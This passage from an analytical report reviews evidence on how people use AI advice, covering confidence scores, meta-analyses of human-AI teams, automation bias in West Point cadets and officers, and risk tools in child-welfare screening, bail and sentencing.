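A confidence score could partly avoid this drawback by helping people see which outputs deserve a closer look. This works only if the scores are lower when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the scores from the model they used for reviews, which were unreliable at first, using reviews whose answers they already knew. A buyer should ask whether the supplier has done the same with data from the place where staff will use the tool.

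The corrected scores helped show where the AI was more likely to be wrong. The researchers divided each set of 50 reviews into a more confident half and a less confident half. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews in the more confident half, and about 18 of the 25 in the other. Someone with time to check only 25 reviews could have found seven of the eight mistakes by checking the less confident half.

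However, rejecting every low-confidence answer would have been less accurate than always following the AI. Each review was either positive or negative, so a person who reversed all 25 low-confidence answers would have got 31 of the 50 reviews right, while a person who followed the AI every time would have got 42. A low score is a reason to investigate, but investigating helps only if the person can work out the right answer. To help people do this, the researchers showed arguments for both answers whenever confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

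There is less evidence that displaying a score improves decisions. In the review experiment, every group that had AI help saw a score, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the advice. Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with and without a message that stated the AI's confidence only when it was uncertain, and found no significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments and found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on average. Some displays may still help in some settings, because an average can hide successes and failures.

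### Why people with AI can do worse than AI alone

The 106 experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 results. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. To combine tests with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of about 5 points.

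People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the ten-point example, these differences are 6.4 and 2.3 points.

The second comparison is demanding because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, while a buyer has to choose beforehand. Where the law requires a person to decide, AI alone isn't an option, so the first comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to buy the tool. But an agency that presents human approval as a safeguard against errors also needs the second, which shows whether the approval removes more errors than it adds.

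The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, people using it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right about 73 per cent of images, people alone about 81 per cent, and people with the AI about 90 per cent. For every 100 images, then, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

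The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to doubt the AI. They did not test this directly, but it fits the bird and hotel figures. If true, it is a problem for governments, which have the most reason to buy AI for tasks it does better than their staff. On those tasks, staff who use AI will probably do better than they did without it, but still make some of its output worse.

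The kind of task mattered too. When people used AI to choose between fixed options, they did worse by 0.27 on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain came from only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Software may help more with creation because it can fill in routine material while a person supplies the idea. An official would be doing creative work when drafting a letter to a claimant and making a decision when stopping her payment.

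In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance, but dividing tasks this way deserves more testing. For example, a benefits office could have software find missing documents, which it may do better than staff, and have the caseworker judge a claimant's reasons.

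None of these averages is a good forecast for a particular product. Nearly all the variation in results came from real differences between the experiments, and the features the researchers examined explain only part of it.

### Language models

Most of that research used software that chose a label or predicted a number. A language model may instead return a page of text in which true and invented sentences read equally well, so readers cannot rely on fluency to spot errors. A single confidence score for the page would not show them which sentences to check.

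Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Their October 2026 preprint covers 420 papers and 1,955 results, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. These results confirm the main finding. The confidence intervals overlap with those from 2024, so the figures do not establish that the shortfall has grown.

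Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't be used to tell whether people with the AI did better than the AI by itself. The same is true when a supplier reports only that staff did better with its chatbot than without it.

In the new data, dividing the task between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The earlier analysis had too few experiments to tell. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, although in 2024 they had made no significant difference. This is consistent with the finding that explanations raise agreement with wrong advice, because if the AI is usually better than the person, agreeing with it more often will improve the person's score even if they are no better at spotting mistakes. The researchers regard these comparisons as exploratory, since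 the experiments that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system from a different company agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the later decisions about which papers to include. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

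Pooled scores combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they can't show whether fluent text makes people miss more errors. Someone may write a better report in less time and still miss an invented fact. An intelligence unit could test its own readers by planting false statements in some of its summaries.

### From the laboratory to a command post or a benefits office

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or clinicians, working alone on tasks with known answers. The results would hold in a headquarters or a benefits office only if several features of the work were similar.

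Expertise usually helps, but it gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study of 27 radiologists that Romeo and Conti describe, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Online workers may also be a poor guide to professionals, since they tended to benefit less from generative AI than other participants did. Simkute (2024) argues in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* that explanations often fail experts because they don't match how experts reason. She proposes designing them according to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. Her framework draws on earlier research and workshops with designers, so it offers designs to test.

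For these results to carry over to real work, errors would have to be about as common as in the experiments, where the AI was wrong on 16 per cent of the reviews, 25 per cent of the meals and 35 per cent of the logic questions. If a fraud tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a caseworker handles 40 cases a day, she will meet fewer than one error a day on average and may stop looking for them. A display that keeps people alert for a quarter of an hour could then stop working within a week.

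People would also need feedback and rewards like those given to the people who judged reviews. They learned after each review whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent, which they could not reach by copying the AI. A caseworker may learn of a mistake only if the claimant appeals, and a commander may never learn of one. Reminding people that they are responsible may not make up for this lack of feedback. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them that the system could make errors led them to check more.

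Time pressure can cancel the benefits of a good design. In an experiment with 40 people, participants were more influenced by the AI's advice when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to look at the problem first. The effect varied with the task. If a caseworker had to wait 30 seconds on each of 40 cases a day, the waits would take 20 minutes, and her manager would have to reduce her other work.

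Experiments with military tasks don't remove these doubts. In one, 160 undergraduates managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, and feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not help them recognise wrong advice. A similar simulation with 142 people found some evidence that informative explanations help. Neither experiment reproduced a headquarters where an analyst sees the display and a commander hears only a summary.

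Participants in the main experiments on explanations and thinking steps saw every item they had to judge, but a targeting tool or a fraud filter removes most items before anyone looks. In a series of experiments on finding objects in images, people had more trouble noticing the AI's missed targets than its false alarms. A benefits office could find out how serious this problem is by adding known frauds to the cases its software clears and checking whether anyone finds them.

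## How do officers and cadets respond to AI advice in experiments?

Most of the experiments described so far involved members of the public or clinicians, but researchers have also begun to test cadets and officers. One line of this work began in 2022, when Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked participants to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. In 2025 the two researchers and a colleague gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

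Participants had to compare an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In the first five rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features could be completely hidden. After answering, participants received an adviser's view and could keep or change their answer.

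The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In some rounds no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

With this design, the advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. That is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants didn't know this, so they had to judge the adviser by its description.

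### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They thought complete beginners would be wary of it, people with a little knowledge would overestimate their understanding of it, and people who knew a lot would recognise its limits as well as its uses. To test this, they scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or studied about AI, and their experience of programming and everyday AI products.

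The results roughly followed the expected pattern. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

The top of this curve is uncertain because few participants scored that high. Half scored below 0.2, and only 25 got both quiz questions completely right. The 16 per cent appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86. Putting 0.86 into the published equation gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for complete beginners.

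It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the raw data, people changed their answers most often when their score was near the average of about 0.22, but the model's curve peaks at about 0.42, higher than most participants scored. Someone planning a course for officers couldn't tell from this how much teaching would take them past the risky stage, or whether teaching would have the same effect as knowledge people had picked up themselves.

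The bigger problem is that changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, yet Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counts accepting good advice the same as accepting bad advice. An analysis in their appendix comes closer to measuring judgement. It covers people who did poorly in practice, and counts only the rounds in which they changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among those with the least background in AI, about 50 per cent of these changes were corrections, as chance would predict, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is the best sign in the study that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, although it again depends on the small number of people with high scores.

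People's skill at the task also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so after more than 25 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to how the AI was described, changing their answers about 20 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still being tested.

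Few participants did well in practice. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would produce 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so calling this automation bias seems harsh. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently, and they got a chance to check this at West Point.

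### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues recruited the cadets from a compulsory course in international relations. They emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, since participants could check those answers for themselves.

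| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Recorded as rejecting right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Model's estimate of how often people followed wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The model's estimates are about twice the raw rates because they count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The raw rates divide errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of those. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8 per cent, and dividing the civilians' 143 by roughly 796 gives 18.0 per cent. These are close to the model's figures, so its adjustments for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and beliefs about AI made little difference. The higher rates are more useful to a commander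 because they show how often people err when the system is wrong.

The difference between the groups is probably real, but the estimate for cadets is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. The cadet estimate is based on 20 errors, and each cadet had only about one easier round with wrong advice from an AI. That also gave them no time to become complacent, as an analyst might after months with a system that is nearly always right.

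The third row seems to show that both groups rejected correct advice very often. Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. However, the figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI.

The paper counts a cadet as following advice only if she changes her answer to match it. A cadet who answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps hers has therefore not followed the advice. If the advice was right, she seems to count as having rejected it. The number of rounds supports this reading. The AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the paper records 229 rejections. A cadet can truly reject right advice only if her first answer was wrong, so cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in at least 229 of 258 easier rounds,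 whereas in practice they had got 77 per cent right.

If cadets were right equally often in the easier rounds, only about 59 of their first answers would have been wrong when the AI was right. Real rejections could then make up at most 11 per cent of the 516 rounds, rather than 44 per cent. The same calculation for civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, gives a maximum of 24 per cent. These limits are rough because practice was easier than the timed rounds, but the published figures still don't show how common aversion was in either group or whether the groups differed. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

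The coding has the opposite effect on the figures for wrong advice. Wrong advice can only do harm when the first answer was right, and cadets probably had more right first answers. If practice scores are a fair guide, cadets gave up about one right answer in ten when the AI disagreed, and civilians about one in three. On this rough estimate, the gap between the groups is wider than the published one.

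A low rate of following wrong advice doesn't prove good judgement. A cadet who ignored the adviser would never have followed wrong advice, and because the advice was no better than chance, ignoring it would not have made her decisions worse on average. With a real system that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same habit would make her decisions much worse. The task also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act on an enemy aircraft when the adviser had stayed silent.

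Kahn and colleagues found better evidence of discernment in how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The matched civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate for well-tested advisers (11.7 per cent) and those still being tested (11.4 per cent). The paper's summary tables give overall rates of change about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

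In this experiment, the description of some advisers as well tested was misleading, because they were wrong as often as the others. The researchers took the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. Such attention is a good habit, but the cadets were responding to a claim about quality that they had no way to check. A commander who reads in a supplier's brochure that a system has been extensively tested is in a similar position, except that she can ask who tested it, where, and how often it failed.

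### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the academic year before the experiment ended was "The Human and the Machine", so some readers took the result as evidence that the teaching works. Defense One (2026) called it reassuring news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical of AI's output". Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference, but they suggest in their conclusion that education and training can reduce this kind of bias.

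The experiment compared two groups that differed in many ways, several of which could explain the result. It included no training and did not compare cadets who had taken a course with cadets who hadn't.

Skill is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap between cadets and civilians. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while civilians did little better than chance. People who can tell that an aircraft is friendly have a reason to keep their answer, whatever they know about AI. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. A civilian who guessed well and a cadet who could identify the aircraft could both get four right and be counted as equally skilled. Some of the effect of skill could therefore still appear in the results as an effect of West Point.

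The two groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely used and their confident mistakes widely known. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is right, but the experiment was about people's willingness to defer to an AI rather than their ability to do the task, and that willingness could well have changed in three years.

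Nationality may also explain some of the gap. The civilians came from nine countries and the researchers' model did not adjust for country, so the gap may partly reflect differences between Americans and other people rather than between cadets and civilians. Motivation may have differed too, because cadets expect to use such systems in war and the director of their own course had invited them to take part.

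Cadets had a higher average AI background score than civilians (0.41 against 0.25), but once the model separated the two groups, the score did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is evidence against the idea that cadets made fewer errors because they knew more about AI. It does not rule the idea out, because the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could miss a pattern in which people with moderate knowledge do worst.

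Horowitz and Kahn had reported that pattern, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had already moved along the curve towards better judgement. But the earlier model's curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, almost exactly the average cadet's score. The later paper calculated the scores slightly differently, so the comparison is loose. If anything, it suggests that cadets should have been among the people most easily swayed, although they were not.

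Military training in general could still have helped, for example by teaching cadets to commit to a judgement under time pressure. The admissions process could also have contributed, if West Point selects people who are already careful. Testing cadets when they arrive and again after a course, and comparing them with cadets who take the course later, would help to separate these explanations.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

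Identifying one aircraft at a time is very different from choosing targets in a headquarters. "Black Box Warfare", a study by another group of researchers, came closer to the headquarters task by copying the interface and functions of a real decision support system that soldiers use for targeting. The study tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

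The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, despite widespread fears of automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion.

This evidence is important because the sample was large, the participants belonged to a military that uses AI in targeting, and the software resembled what they might use at work. It is also consistent with the West Point result on one point: people with military training do not automatically do what an AI suggests.

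It is harder to say whether the Israeli participants were wrong to resist. An officer who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may accept that the software has found the right person and still think the attack would be unlawful or wrong. To call her refusal algorithm aversion, researchers need to show that she would have accepted the same recommendation from a human analyst, or that following the system would have led to better decisions by a standard that counts harm to civilians.

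The same question applies to the finding about explanations, because in other experiments explanations also made participants more likely to agree with wrong advice. If an explanation persuades an officer to approve a strike that she was right to refuse, it has made her decision worse even though it reduced her aversion to AI advice.

### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets will not make major decisions about AI for many years. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers much closer to that point. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. An earlier account of the October 2023 survey, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported nearly 100 usable responses and described the group as a convenience sample, which means that it does not represent the armed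 forces as a whole.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment. Each officer read descriptions of nine invented AI systems in a large war against a powerful enemy and rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale. The survey software randomly varied nine features in the descriptions, such as the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko then compared average ratings to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered trust.

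The table converts his main estimates into points on the five-point scale.

| Change in the system | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|
| **Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2** | Down 1.2 points |
| **Maximum precision instead of moderate** | Up 0.4 |
| **International regulation instead of none** | Up 0.4 |
| **Full autonomy instead of control shared with people** | Down 0.4 |
| **Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes** | Up 0.3 |
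| **High contribution to the mission instead of medium** | Up 0.2 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. One officer would distrust any system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Officers were particularly unwilling to trust fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes, but they preferred shared control to fully manual operation.

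Officers' trust in the system did not clearly depend on whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space. They also did not clearly trust it more when China or Russia already had it, even though leaders often justify buying military AI, perhaps with good reason, by pointing to rivals who are doing the same.

Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, which slightly overstates his results. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), their average trust in even fully autonomous systems was 0.59, above the neutral midpoint. Only the systems that killed the most civilians scored below it, at 0.47. The officers' trust depended on conditions, most of which a buyer could write into a contract or a set of orders.

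Lushenko's survey is better evidence about officers' trust in AI-enabled weapons and sensors than about their trust in software that advises a president. It asked officers to imagine that army forces had adopted "a new AI-enabled military technology", without specifying a strategic use. Lushenko presented the survey in 2024 as a study of trust on the battlefield, and in the 2026 article as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

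The survey also told officers how each system had performed, including how many people had died, which a commander would not know when making a decision. Officers who gave a lower rating to a system that had killed thousands may have been condemning the result rather than predicting that the system would fail. An officer could give a system the lowest rating while being confident that it would do exactly what its makers promise.

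### Cadets, officers and rank

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission.

This could cause trouble in a unit where lieutenants use a tool every day and a colonel answers for the results. The lieutenants might accept a certain rate of false alarms in return for success, while the colonel would have switched the tool off at that rate. She can only set a limit on false alarms if she knows they disagree.

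Lushenko suggests that the difference may be generational, because the cadets grew up with digital technology. But the officers also had decades of service, and some had probably seen equipment fail or civilians die. If experience explains their caution, today's cadets will become more cautious as they rise, but if upbringing explains it, the officer corps will become more trusting as the cadets replace their seniors. A single survey of each group can't show which explanation is right. Among the senior officers, rank made only a limited difference.

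These cadets seem at odds with those at West Point, who were warier of AI advice than civilians, but the two studies used different comparison groups. Cadets could be both more cautious than civilians their own age and less cautious than officers twice their age. The tasks also differed, with one group identifying aircraft and the other rating imaginary systems.

There is a little evidence from outside the United States. Lushenko reports that a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College judged military AI by largely the same factors as his American sample. The American results are therefore less likely to reflect purely national attitudes, but this is again evidence about what officers think.

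### From stated trust to actual decisions

In the West Point experiment, participants' attitudes did not match their behaviour well. Cadets had a slightly higher average trust score than the civilians (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Individual scores did not predict who would be misled either, so an army could not use a questionnaire like this one to identify the officers most likely to follow wrong advice.

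On individual questions, more cadets than civilians found AI exciting and thought it had many benefits, but more of them also called it dangerous. The widest gap was over whether AI is "sinister", which cadets tended to reject and civilians were slightly more likely to accept than reject. Among civilians, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Cadets' doubts about AI's accuracy could help explain why they stuck to their own answers, but Kahn and colleagues did not test the effect of those doubts separately.

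Lushenko's survey measured only attitudes. His officers gave the same rating 87 per cent of the time when he repeated a scenario, which shows that they meant their answers at the time. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The same officer might still approve an AI's list of targets at four in the morning, with requests waiting and no staff free to check. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

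Officers can also rely on AI less than their survey answers suggest. An officer who says in a survey that she trusts precise, well-regulated systems may refuse to use one after it makes a single embarrassing mistake. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by giving officers real AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording what they do with it.

In all these experiments, people decided for themselves whether to accept a suggestion. But in a headquarters, staff may have standing procedures for when to accept an AI's output, and a junior officer who follows them isn't showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if such procedures require more trust than the system deserves, the senior officers who wrote them caused the overreliance. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, and repeating their own experiment with sergeants and mid- and late-career officers.

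None of these studies reports observing a serving general or minister making a decision with AI advice. The war-college officers were the closest in rank, but they rated descriptions rather than making decisions. The West Point cadets made decisions, but about a task that Horowitz and Kahn say fairly junior personnel would normally do.

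## How do civil servants and judges use algorithmic advice?

Courts and welfare offices have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study officials' decisions in real cases as well as in experiments. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and most of the software is simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in the criminal courts and found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. A typical one adds up points for a person's age and criminal record.

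Pretrial risk tools are only moderately accurate. Suppose two defendants are picked at random, one who went on to miss a hearing or commit a crime and one who did neither. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six of these tools would give the first defendant the higher risk score between 64 and 73 per cent of the time. An official who often departs from their advice is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

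### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that draws on welfare, criminal justice and health records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

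A software fault then corrupted some of the scores, often by feeding the model a zero where the records held a different value. This created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what call workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

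The call workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but its choice of reports changed. Among reports that should have scored 18 or more for removal from home, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They did not follow the tool blindly, though. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports it flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, but only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. So they had some ability to spot mistaken flags, although they still investigated more than half of those reports.

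Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that deserved a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Call workers did not show the same skill with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The study can't distinguish between two possible reasons for this difference. One is that the missing data pushed some scores down a long way, which made those mistakes easier to see. The other is that a call worker takes little personal risk by opening a case with a low score but a lot by closing one with a high score.

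De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call workers did well partly because they heard the caller and could look up the family's records, where the correct data still appeared. The workers had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether staff who started later would do as well. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the data behind each score, the workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

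All of this measures call workers against the score the tool should have displayed. That score could also be wrong about a child, for example if the records contained a mistake. Call workers would find such an error much harder to catch, because they would see the same mistake on both screens.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

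*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial that randomised whether the judge saw this recommendation in 1,891 cases. The table shows the share of cases in which the judge set cash bail, calculated from the paper's figures.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula recommended cash bail** | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
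| **Formula recommended a signature bond** | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| **All cases** | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to follow it, whether it was for or against cash bail, and the overall use of cash bail barely changed. The judge agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time without seeing it and 76 per cent of the time after seeing it, a net change of about one decision in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the 70 per cent figure as how often judges in this trial followed the PSA, but the judge had not seen the recommendation in those cases. An agency that measures a tool's influence by how often staff agree with it will therefore greatly overstate that influence.

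It is hard to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because nobody can know whether a person who received cash bail would have caused trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the decisions without knowing this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge gives signature bonds to 750 of them. In the group without recommendations, 150 of the 750 miss court and 600 return. In the group with recommendations, 130 miss court and 620 return. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would return if released, so the 20 extra people who returned would otherwise have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The tool has therefore prevented 20 wrong releases and 20 unnecessary bails, and we can work this out without knowing how many of the other 250 in each group would have returned.

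In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement of this kind for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and more of its bail decisions would have affected people who would have caused no trouble.

How much worse the formula does than the judge depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releasing someone who commits a crime. For violent crime, the judge alone does better as long as unnecessary bail is at least about a third as bad as such a release. Someone who thinks the release is ten times worse can't conclude this from the trial. The formula is also harsh partly because of where its designers set the threshold, so a more lenient formula based on the same scores might have done better.

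The results are based on interim data from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method rather than as the trial's final results. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also reported little overall effect. It found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores.

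### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above or below the score at which the recommendation changed, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those who just qualified for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

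The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders whom the guidelines recommended for an alternative to imprisonment received one. Low-scoring offenders got shorter sentences and high-scoring ones got longer sentences, so total imprisonment for nonviolent offences stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

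How judges treat young people explains much of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of further crime, so it raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. The scores made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who shows leniency to a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that the offender will probably reoffend but still think a long sentence would be unjust.

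Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, simulated bail decisions made by a machine-learning model. They estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such simulations overstate the gains because they treat a judge's mercy as a prediction error.

The objection is weaker for the judges in that simulation, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They released defendants whose predicted risk was 75 per cent nearly as often as those whose predicted risk was 48 per cent, which is hard to explain as mercy. Stevenson and Doleac still expect that judges' reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too, whatever the law says. Judges probably both mispredict risk and pursue other aims, and an agency that wants to know how much a tool could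 help has to find out how much each contributes to their decisions.

Judges can also have information that a tool lacks, but only some use it well. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted little.

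Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found an apparently larger effect, a 37 per cent fall in the odds of incarceration. If 40 defendants in 100 would otherwise have gone to jail, that would reduce the number to about 30. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight, even though it covers only one place and one tool.

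### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

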